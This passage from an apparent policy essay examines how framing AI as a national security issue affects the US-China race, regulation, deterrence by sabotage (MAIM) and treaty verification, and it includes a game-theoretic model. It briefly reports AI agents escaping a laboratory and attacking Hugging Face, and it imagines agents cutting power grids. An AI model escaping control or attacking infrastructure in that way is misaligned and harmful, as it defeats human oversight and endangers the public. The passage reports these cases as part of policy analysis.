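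Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, worry about a different transfer of power, from public bodies to AI companies. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found formal risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has set a comparable public limit for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety groups have instead decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable, using talk of an arms race to justify putting AI into military systems under weaker standards than engineers apply to other dangerous technology.

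They also criticize claims about human extinction, which they consider speculative and just as useful to companies that want to set their own standards. They would therefore not be satisfied if speakers warned of a threat to humanity instead of the nation. But Starr's career complicates their argument, because he developed his limits during a nuclear arms race. Fear of the Soviet Union did not prevent strict safety rules, at least for civilian power stations.

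### Secrecy as a brake

Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to vet their staff and give each person only the information their work requires. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he accepts that intense security might slow progress by tens of percent, but thinks the slowdown is worthwhile because a fast project that leaks gives its results to competitors.

Other security measures would be even slower. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built from existing parts could put Chinese sabotage deep inside American data centres. Replacing the suppliers would take years, and the report says the country may not have that long. A security frame can therefore slow a project down if taken seriously, and officials can also invoke security to hold a product back, as the June 2026 licensing order for Anthropic's models shows.

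The harm to outside scrutiny is harder to measure but probably larger. Outsiders know a good deal about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face because the company could speak publicly and METR could investigate the agents' behaviour. If the same agents had escaped from a classified laboratory, officials might have kept the incident secret, and researchers elsewhere could not have learned from it. Futerman adds that after 1945 the atomic scientists who wanted international control lost influence as the national security establishment took over the subject.

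Secrecy also weakens Aschenbrenner's own plan. If a secret laboratory paused for six months, China couldn't tell that work had stopped. It would have no reason to slow down in return, and its analysts might assume the worst.

### Regulation as a gift to China

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should remove the rules that slow its AI companies, win the race, and deal with safety afterwards. He finds this belief in the advice companies gave in March 2025, when the White House asked for input on its AI Action Plan.

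OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could damage the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon said open markets served the country's security best.

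Anthropic supported the aim to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly. Companies that shared this language therefore asked for different things, and Anthropic used it to ask for more government oversight. Abiri's quotations illustrate a pattern but don't measure how common it was.

American politicians also use competition with China to argue against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. This argument may weaken support for regulation, but it did not save the provision, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to one.

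Companies also used this argument before the current race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook plainly had other reasons to oppose a breakup. A company that dislikes a rule will use whatever argument works, so citing China is poor evidence that fear of China is its motive. The security frame matters here if it makes legislators more willing to agree with the company.

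Abiri's main objection is that giving up rules to stay ahead in AI would not work. For it to work, the lead would have to last, rules would have to cause serious delay, and arriving first would have to prevent more harm than careless deployment causes. He doubts all three. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, the best American model's lead over its best Chinese competitor fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies had about ten times as much computing capacity at the time. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and people's preferences between two answers are weak evidence of which model could automate research. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on whether rules hold back innovation concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

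Aschenbrenner could accept that leads disappear quickly and draw the opposite conclusion. He wants secrecy because he expects American companies to lose their advantage by guarding it badly. Whether he is right depends on how knowledge spreads. Better security can stop theft, but it does little to stop Chinese engineers from finding cheaper methods themselves. It also can't protect models that developers publish for anyone to download, which included about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023.

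Abiri and Aschenbrenner also disagree about the value of a short lead. Abiri thinks a few months' advantage is too small to justify lasting risks, while Aschenbrenner thinks it could be decisive once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Measurements of how fast ordinary chatbots catch up cannot resolve that disagreement.

### How China responds

Chinese leaders talk about AI in similar terms. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and calling AI "a strategic technology" in April 2025. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others.

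This resembles a security dilemma, but American restrictions on chip sales did not prompt Xi's 2018 instruction, because they came four years later. Earlier American successes may have contributed to China's ambitions, just as ChatGPT later alarmed China, according to Zeng.

China's reaction to the chip controls is better evidence of a response in kind. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, got computing power through cloud services and worked harder on replacements. DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips that American rules had restricted. The controls may have slowed China down, as intended, but they also gave it a stronger reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

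Abiri sees a narrower version of the Regulation Sacrifice in China. The first draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required every service to get a licence in advance and meet an accuracy standard that was unrealistic for companies. The final rules dropped both requirements but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri admits that the evidence about the government's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials do not debate such choices in public.

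If he is right, the Party relaxed rules that slowed companies but kept those that protected its own power. The threat a government names helps explain which rules it keeps. A government worried about subversive content will regulate what chatbots write, and one worried about a foreign rival will restrict what its companies sell abroad. Neither worry gives a government much reason to limit how powerful its own models become.

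### Warnings about the word "race"

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned early about this language in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. The talk alone could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. It could also start a real race, which would increase the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good, and thought researchers could help change the language.

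Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong term because military spending on AI was too low to count as one. He was more worried that each military would skip tests for fear that another would deploy its systems first. This can happen even if spending hardly rises, so the lack of an arms race in the strict sense is only slightly reassuring.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a race between the United States and China to superintelligence went beyond the evidence about China, and that acting on them could make them true. Some popular writing presents the race as a story. In the scenario "AI 2027", for example, developers press on because they believe they will otherwise lose to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction".

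By late 2026, "fiction" no longer described the American side of the race well, because the officials directing AI policy spoke openly of staying first. It is less clear whether Chinese leaders are racing to superintelligence or only trying not to fall behind in AI generally. The 2026 article on technological lock-in suggests that it would be better to find out before either government builds its defences around AI.

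### Did the frame cause the change?

These writers give good reasons to expect race rhetoric to have effects, but they have not measured how much it speeds up AI development. Commercial competition is the obvious alternative explanation, and it came first. Google hurried to catch up with OpenAI, a fellow American company, after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Aschenbrenner himself uses Google's recovery to illustrate how quickly China might compete once it tried. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, most of them presumably to make a profit.

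To show that the security frame influenced a decision, researchers would need evidence from before the decision as well as the speeches that justified it. Suppose Congress funded the Commission's Manhattan-style programme next year. Drafts and minutes might show that legislators who had opposed the money changed their minds after briefings about China. If they had already promised their districts the data centres, the briefings probably mattered less.

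Comparing companies would also help. If firms that worked for the military shortened their safety tests more than other firms with similar competitors and investors, commercial pressure alone would not explain the difference. Researchers would still have to check whether the military had hired firms that were already less careful.

A third test would be how officials respond to new information about the rival. If American policy responds to China's actual programme, convincing intelligence that China is far behind should lead officials to relax. If they carry on regardless, as they did after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, their framing of the problem is probably part of the reason. Military contractors and agencies defending their budgets could produce the same result, so this test would also need evidence of who argued for what.

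The closest thing to a test so far came in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and other company heads endorsed at least part of what he said. If the only obstacle had been each company's fear of losing customers to the others, the government could have helped by coordinating them. But Trump and Clayton refused to back a pause and cited foreign competition as a reason. Trump also dislikes regulation on other grounds, so he might have refused anyway.

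The administration did not order anyone to speed up, though, and left companies free to slow down on their own. So far, the security frame better explains why Washington will not organize a slowdown than why the companies were already moving so fast.

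## When could a security frame help to produce binding limits?

In 2026 American officials used security language mostly to explain why they would not slow AI down. The same language could still lead to limits if officials feared something other than losing a race. A government that limits its own AI development gives up money and possibly military power, and it is unlikely to do that for a danger it considers minor.

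### Attention, agencies and access

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that governments have often controlled dangerous technology only after people recognized an extreme risk. It cites nuclear arms control and the ban on biological weapons. It also draws on Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who argued in 1979 that modern technology threatened the continuation of human life. Jonas thought fear was a useful guide because people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve.

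Proponents of a security frame give fear too much credit for past arms limits. Nixon gave up germ weapons largely because the United States could do without them, and fear of nuclear war helped to build up arsenals long before it helped to limit them. But the frame can still help by getting a president's attention. Presidents have time for only a few problems, and claiming that an issue threatens survival is one of the surest ways to make it a priority and keep it one through months of difficult bargaining.

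Security agencies also have resources that civilian regulators lack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's civilian body for AI testing, has a budget of just $10 million, which is less than a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn. Intelligence services already search for hidden weapons programmes abroad, and could search for hidden data centres.

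Some tests also require classified information. The collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in November 2024 Anthropic announced it had put a Claude model on a top-secret computer system. This let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, check whether the model would reveal sensitive nuclear information. A consumer protection office couldn't run such a test, because its staff aren't allowed to know the answers.

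The last advantage of a security frame is that it could help inspectors get the access they need. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that many proposed rules, such as a duty to report the training of very large models, need no securitization. But they expect that securitization would have to come before a government or international agency could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. Inspectors would have to enter private data centres and see trade secrets. Under an international agreement, a state would also have to admit officials who might report to its rival. Legislators might accept this if survival were at stake, even if they would refuse it as a consumer protection measure.

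Officials might still not use their access to impose limits. The Pentagon, for example, invoked national security against Anthropic because the company wanted to keep two limits on military use.

### Protecting others by accident

A government can make other countries safer without meaning to. In an example from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, a state fears that somebody will use AI to develop a biological weapon. It might require its AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for DNA sequences that could have dangerous uses. The state would do this to protect its own citizens, but preventing an epidemic would also protect people in other countries. Other governments have a similar motive, because none of them wants private groups to acquire the destructive power of a state.

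In another of their examples, rivalry could lead the US government to require AI companies to protect the weights of their most advanced models so that China cannot copy them. Better security would also keep the weights away from criminals and terrorists, and might make AI progress less likely to speed up beyond anyone's control.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects of securitization depend more on how a government defines the threat and responds to it than on whose survival it invokes. Engineered viruses, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI would harm individual nations as well as humanity. A government that fears them for selfish reasons may therefore adopt policies that benefit everyone, but one that mainly fears losing to a rival may make wider agreement harder.

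Whether a security frame supports binding limits depends more on the named threat than on the referent object. An American president who says that AI systems nobody can control endanger the nation has a reason to restrain American companies, but if she says that Chinese AI endangers it, she has a reason to help those companies go faster. Whether she says that uncontrolled AI endangers Americans or everybody makes comparatively little difference to her domestic policy.

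The referent object still affects how a government treats foreign sales and foreign users. A government that cares only about its own citizens could let companies sell a system abroad that it would not allow at home. It could also deny foreigners access to a dangerous model without otherwise restricting it, as the US Commerce Department tried to do in June 2026.

The two examples also limit different things. Biological safeguards restrict what a model can do, whereas securing its weights restricts only who can have it and leaves the developer free to train a stronger one. Aschenbrenner wants tight security because it would preserve America's lead. Chinese officials might benefit from a measure that keeps American models away from terrorists, but they would have little reason to see it as cooperation.

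National measures also have limited reach, since American safeguards achieve little if a terrorist can download a foreign model that answers the same questions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore suggest that states could start with the shared risks they can reduce alone, and then negotiate over the rest. Getting one government to act is easier than coordinating many. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on an enormous scale, so it is still unclear how national measures would lead to a reliable agreement.

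### A game between two states

In an illustrative game with invented payoffs, two rival states each decide whether to limit their AI development or race. If both limit it, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will limit. If the state limits too, its expected payoff is 3p, since it gets 3 when the rival limits and nothing when the rival races. If it races, its expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is therefore better by 1, whatever the value of p. Both states reason this way, so both race, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both limited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve it, because a state that was certain its rival would limit would still gain by racing.

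Now suppose both states believe that any racing, by either of them, costs each of them an expected loss C. They might think, for example, that an AI system that escaped control in one country would do as much damage in the other. The calculation then changes as follows:

- A state that limits gets 3 if its rival limits and −C if its rival races, so it can expect 3p − C(1 − p).
- A state that races suffers the loss either way, so it can expect 3p + 1 − C.
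- Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves pC − 1.

Limiting is therefore better when pC is greater than 1. If C is 4, p must exceed 0.25.

Finally, suppose a state loses another 4 if it limits while its rival races, because the rival could then dominate it. With C still at 4, limiting brings 3p − 8(1 − p) and racing brings 3p − 3. The difference is 8p − 5, so limiting is better only when p exceeds 0.625.

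| Outcome for one state | Original game | With a shared loss of 4 | With a further loss of 4 for falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Both race | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Limiting is better if | Never | p is above 0.25 | p is above 0.625 |

Fear of AI makes agreement possible in this game, because a state that expects restraint from its rival no longer gains by racing. Fear of the rival means a state needs more assurance before it will limit. If the states feared only each other and C were zero, limiting would never be better than racing. With both fears present, C would have to rise from 4 to 16 to bring the required p back down to 0.25. A speaker who warns about both AI and China in the same speech may therefore undo much of the effect of the warning about AI.

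The states must also believe that their own racing is dangerous. If each thinks only the other's AI could cause the loss, racing is again better by 1. Warnings about AI "in the wrong hands" may frighten a government without giving it a reason to limit itself.

If better safety techniques cut C from 4 to 2 and nothing else changes, the required p in the second version doubles to 0.5, because racing has become less frightening. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in a more detailed model of a technology race. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that investment in safety could increase the overall risk in that model by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

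Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use similar payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which states that both race get 2 each, then cut this to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They also cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival limits, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting, so at this stage of their argument it has a reason to race unless it is certain that the rival will not.

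Their better argument is that p is not fixed. A country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, and holding back makes the rival less likely to race. A country that accounts for this would limit its AI development more readily than the simple game suggests.

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, can raise p by giving each state evidence about what its rival is doing. It can also reduce the loss from being wrong. If inspectors detected cheating early enough to cut the extra loss from 4 to 1, the required p would fall from 0.625 to 0.4. Inspectors do not have to be infallible, as long as they find violations in time for the other state to respond.

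### A treaty or a threat of sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known security plan for restraining AI, relies on threats more than promises. It recommends viewing AI through a "national security lens", but names terrorists and uncontrolled AI as dangers alongside rival states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

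*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country close to building superintelligence would alarm its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it and destroy them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it. Well-placed or blackmailed insiders could then tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. A state that expects such sabotage has little reason to start the project.

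Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes non-proliferation to deal with terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, help protect model weights, and encourage companies to build in safeguards against misuse. Rival states can want this even if they distrust each other. The remaining part of the strategy, competitiveness, is harder to reconcile with restraint because it includes AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories, which could make a rival more afraid of falling behind.

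Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" because each side would fear the other's secret work. In the game, this means p is too low. They also expect states to break treaties unless somebody threatens force. That claim is too sweeping, because the Montreal Protocol worked with trade restrictions rather than threats of force.

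Deterrence works by changing the payoffs. Suppose that in the original game, where nobody fears AI itself, the threat of sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Limiting is then the better reply to a rival that limits, but racing is still better against a rival that races, so limiting is the better choice only if p exceeds 0.5. Deterrence can reduce the need for trust, but it doesn't remove it in this version of the game.

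In practice, the plan would be rather like an arms control agreement with sabotage as the penalty. It would depend on much of the same intelligence needed to verify a treaty, because a state can sabotage only a project it has found, and it has to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from a data centre that serves a popular chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. They want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, comparable to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

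That penalty has serious drawbacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies will improve their defences, perhaps with AI's help. If hackers and spies can no longer get in, missiles may be the only threat left, and a government could fire them at the wrong data centre because of faulty intelligence. Deterrence also fails if a leader does not understand that a project will provoke an attack. And sabotage can delay AI progress but probably not stop it, because researchers can improve algorithms without a huge data centre. Eventually they might not need one even for the most advanced systems.

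Keeping sabotage covert also weakens it as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable, which makes it easy to disguise an attack as bad luck, but they say deterrence requires everyone to know that rivals are ready to strike. Secrecy reduces the risk of retaliation, but a government that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure will try again.

If states can verify a treaty, they have a strong reason to prefer it to a sabotage regime. Cheating on a treaty would lose the other party time, while a misjudged attack under a sabotage regime could start a war between two nuclear powers.

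### Why inspectors may not get in

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states can verify limits on AI itself. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look nearly identical and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power station can learn a lot about the station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. To verify limits on an advanced AI model, they argue, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how people use it. This could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets, so a state might refuse inspections even if it wanted mutual limits.

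Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members could require special hardware, separate networks or technical watermarks in AI-enabled weapons. Choices like these once made it possible to tell long-range missiles from space rockets, although nobody made them for that purpose. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed both in similar ways. Later they put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground.

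The cartel might help states to limit particular weapons. It would do much less about uncontrolled civilian systems, such as the agents from a commercial laboratory that attacked Hugging Face. Countries outside the cartel could also see it as unfair, since its members would make the rules and impose stricter ones on everybody else.

The size of the dead zone depends on what a treaty limits. If it banned certain kinds of algorithm, inspectors would have to read the code. If it limited the size of training runs, they might learn much of what they needed from the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it used. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, finds that several treat chips much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium. Limits on training runs would work only while the most advanced AI requires large, visible data centres, which will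 not be for long if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the progress of algorithms.

Rivals can also work on verification before they agree on limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that this Joint Verification Experiment helped later arms control agreements. The paper considers whether joint research on AI safety would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal secrets or let one side harm the other, and finds on these grounds that verification may be one of the more suitable subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a speculative tool, an AI system that would inspect a project and confirm that it followed the rules without revealing anything else. Both sides would have to trust the system, so they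 would probably have to build it together.

Even with good inspectors, the two governments may disagree about when to stop. Ferguson wants a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He wrote in June 2026, after Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. Ferguson argues that China must fear a crippling cyberattack while it lacks a comparable model, and that it might take control of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, before its position gets worse. He thinks China needs arms control now because it is behind, and proposes that the two countries prevent the spread of models as capable as Mythos.

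But Ferguson also says that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its nuclear arms until it had caught up, which suggests that China would wait as well. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who similarly argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. An agreement that froze the situation Ferguson describes would leave the United States with a type of model that China lacked, so Beijing would have reason to see it as another Baruch Plan.

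Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a leading state could reassure its rival by sharing some technology, making its projects more transparent, or deliberately leaving its data centres open to attack. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, but he recognizes that companies looking for investment have strong reasons to do so. In the game, such exaggeration increases the loss a state expects from falling behind, so the state needs more assurance before it will accept limits.

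### What an emergency changes

A crisis can make politicians consider agreements that they would normally dismiss. The shock of the atomic bomb led governments to build bombs, but Hatz reports that it also made politicians consider plans like Baruch's between 1944 and 1951.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had mixed effects too. Fear of nuclear war gave leaders a reason to talk, and within a year Washington and Moscow had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. But Soviet leaders who feared another humiliation also had a reason to arm, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building the long-range missiles it had lacked in 1962.

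The same AI emergency could lead governments to limit AI or to give their militaries more powerful AI, depending on whom they blame. Suppose AI agents shut down the electricity supply in several countries and hundreds of people die. For the first few days, nobody knows whether a company lost control of the agents or a foreign government sent them. Much of the public would be frightened enough to accept almost any strong response. If leaders conclude that a company lost control, they could order a halt to similar systems and send inspectors into data centres. If they blame a foreign government, they are more likely to retaliate and equip their own military with more powerful agents.

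Evidence may arrive too late to settle the matter. Officials will probably start with an explanation and a plan they already have, and a defence ministry that has spent years preparing for a Chinese attack will have both. Governments that want limits would therefore need inspection methods and a draft agreement ready before an emergency.

They would also need a quick way to tell each other what had happened. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 sets no limits on AI, but it could affect which threat leaders name. If an American company's AI agents disabled a Chinese port and Washington promptly admitted that the company had lost control of them, Beijing would have some reason to treat the event as an accident. If Washington said nothing for a day, Chinese leaders would be more likely to call it an attack.

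## Is AI better governed through ordinary politics?

Framing AI as a security threat might get inspectors into data centres, but the founders of securitization theory thought that the harms of treating an issue as an emergency usually outweigh such gains. Baele and Thomson quote a 2000 paper in which Wæver and Carsten Bagge Laustsen gave "anti-democratic effects" and a tendency towards escalation as reasons to prefer desecuritization. Rita Floyd disagrees with them and argues that securitization is sometimes morally right.

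### What emergencies do to debate

A legislator who questions an emergency measure can look as if she does not care whether the country survives, and officials can refuse to show her the evidence. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) describes how securitization lets leaders keep information from the public, so people may not press for an end to it even though they would if they knew more. If a government classified its tests of an AI model, for example, outsiders could not tell whether the danger had passed. The same leaders also decide what the threat is and what to do about it, which gives them more power than they would have in an ordinary dispute.

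Securitization also creates enemies. Wæver used the environment as a test case in 1995 and borrowed a warning from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who thought the idea of the nation was closely tied to war and "us vs. them" thinking. People who look for threats abroad tend to overlook what their own country contributes to a problem. American companies lead the development of AI, so an American official who looks for the danger only in China will miss much of it.

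Wæver also cited Richard Moss, who argued that security threats lead to centralized responses by military and intelligence agencies, and that such responses suit few environmental problems. Security also means defending what already exists, whether or not it deserves protection. In AI, this could mean protecting companies that already work for the government from newer competitors.

Buzan preferred to treat environmental damage as part of the economy, so that producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count its costs. For AI, this would mean making developers pay for the harm their systems cause, through liability law or compulsory insurance. That could work well for fraud or a cyberattack on a hospital. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

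Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, but Hansen quotes him as accepting that some prospects are so worrying that responsibility requires securitization "in order to block the worst". He refused to lay down general rules for recognizing these cases because he regarded every political situation as unique. A government can therefore take little guidance on AI from his preference unless it already knows whether AI is one of the exceptions.

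Claudia Aradau took the democratic objection further in *Security and the democratic scene* (2004). She argues that emergencies require speed and divide people into those to protect and those to fear, whereas democracy takes time and lets anyone contest a decision as an equal. Returning an issue to the usual officials is therefore not enough for her. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes her as writing that security "needs to be struggled against" by appealing to emancipation. For AI, this would mean giving nurses, translators and people in countries without an AI industry a say in how much risk companies may take. The idea is attractive, but an open debate could still end in a decision to race, and democracies don't give people in other countries a vote.

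Taureck thought that moral critics such as Aradau had misunderstood securitization theory, whose purpose is to study what security does, not what it should do. An analyst can trace how an issue became securitized without approving or disapproving. Taureck, who now publishes as Rita Floyd, has since written her own moral theory. Other critics call securitization theory Eurocentric, and Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit accuse it of racism, a charge that Wæver and Buzan have forcefully rejected, as Baele and Thomson and Critical Legal Thinking report.

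### Out of security, but into what?

An issue can stop being treated as an emergency without being opened to debate. Hansen divides desecuritization into four forms. In "change through stabilisation", rivals discuss an issue in other terms while their larger conflict continues, as in the détente of the 1970s. The dialogue on AI between the United States and China looks like an early attempt at this. In "replacement", a new threat displaces the old one. The US government, for instance, might stop treating Chinese AI as a danger and focus on terrorists who download open models. "Rearticulation" means resolving the threat so that people can debate the issue normally. "Silencing" means removing the issue from public debate.

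AI policy could easily drop out of public debate, because safety standards are technical and a government could hand them to a committee of engineers whom few voters have heard of. Hansen sees some appeal in this when an issue is so contentious that any attention might turn it back into an emergency. She imagines a cheap cure for HIV/AIDS, after which officials might protect treatment funding by keeping the disease out of politics. But a committee that decides how much risk from AI is acceptable is making a political choice, whoever sits on it. Hansen therefore prefers to use "desecuritization" only for a move into public debate.

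### When is an emergency justified?

Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory to securitization. Jessica Wolfendale's *White Supremacy as an Existential Threat* describes Floyd's three sets of principles, for starting, conducting and ending a securitization. The table applies Floyd's eleven conditions to an imaginary case in which a government says that uncontrolled AI threatens humanity, bans training runs above a certain size, and sends inspectors into data centres to enforce the ban.

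| Floyd's condition | Applied to the ban | Does it depend on how likely catastrophe is? |
|---|---|---|
| *Starting:* a real and sufficiently probable threat to survival | Experts disagree about the probability | Yes |
| A referent object that serves basic human needs | Humanity qualifies, but a country's lead in AI does not | No |
| A sincere intention to protect it | The ban fails if its purpose is to hurt a rival | No |
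| More expected good than harm | Lives saved, against lost benefits and new conflicts | Yes |
| A better chance of success than doing nothing or using ordinary politics | Doubtful if other countries carry on training | Partly |
| *Conduct:* measures aimed only at the declared threat | Inspectors may count chips but not read customers' messages | No |
| Effective measures that do as little harm as possible | A ban on the largest training runs, not on all AI | Partly |
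| Respect for relevant human rights | Researchers keep their right to a fair trial | No |
| *Ending:* a prompt end once the threat has passed, or at once if the securitization was unjust | Somebody must be able to tell when AI has become safe | Yes |
| A public announcement that the measures are over | The government says so and the inspectors leave | No |
| Steps to prevent a relapse | Ordinary safety rules take over from the ban | No |

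Floyd requires a real threat, unlike the Copenhagen School, which leaves it to others to decide whether a danger exists. A threat can meet this requirement even if no government has declared it. For example, Wolfendale argues that white supremacy in the United States meets Floyd's definition of an objective threat to African Americans.

AI is a much harder case for the requirement. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, and expert judgements range from negligible to more likely than not. In a master's thesis, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) objects that the theory does not account for how complicated it is to evaluate threats. That is a fair complaint about AI in particular, since two governments could apply Floyd's test honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

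The theory uses probability both to weigh the benefits of a measure and to decide whether the threat is likely enough to justify it. Suppose the ban would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 0.2% to 0.1%. With about eight billion people alive, it would save eight million lives in expectation, a large benefit to weigh against some lost economic growth. But the same arithmetic would justify emergency measures against almost anything that somebody says might end the human race. Floyd's requirement that the threat itself be sufficiently probable blocks this argument, however many lives are at stake, though the probability required is open to dispute.

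A ban could also increase the danger. If a rival government responded by speeding up a secret project, and this raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.3%, expected deaths would rise by eight million. A government therefore can't use the size of the danger to help justify emergency measures until it knows that those measures would reduce the danger.

Even someone certain that catastrophe is coming would have to meet the conditions about sincerity and human rights. Real cases can fail these conditions whether or not people agree about how dangerous AI is. If the California judge was right that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic to punish a critic, the blacklisting fails the sincerity condition. The Commerce Department's licensing order of June 2026 ended publicly within three weeks, which counts in its favour. But Lutnick never explained in his letter what the threat was, so outsiders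 cannot check whether there was a good reason to issue the order.

Consent is a harder problem when the referent object is humanity. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Floyd argues that a state's duty of care towards its citizens can require it to override their objections. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, people in the affected parts of West Africa strongly opposed measures meant to protect them. An American president can claim such a duty towards Americans, but hardly towards Brazilians.

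States could act together instead. Floyd (2018), in *Collective securitization in the EU*, asks whether that would require unanimity or at least a majority. Neither rule fits AI well, because unanimity would let any one state block protection for everyone, and a majority of the world's states might include neither of the two countries that lead in AI.

### Risk without an enemy

Olaf Corry, who later criticized Sears's idea of existential security, described a middle way in *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012). Riskification, as he called it, frames a problem as a risk, such as a badly maintained dam, rather than a direct threat, such as an approaching army. People cannot usually defeat a risk, but they can lower it and prepare for what remains.

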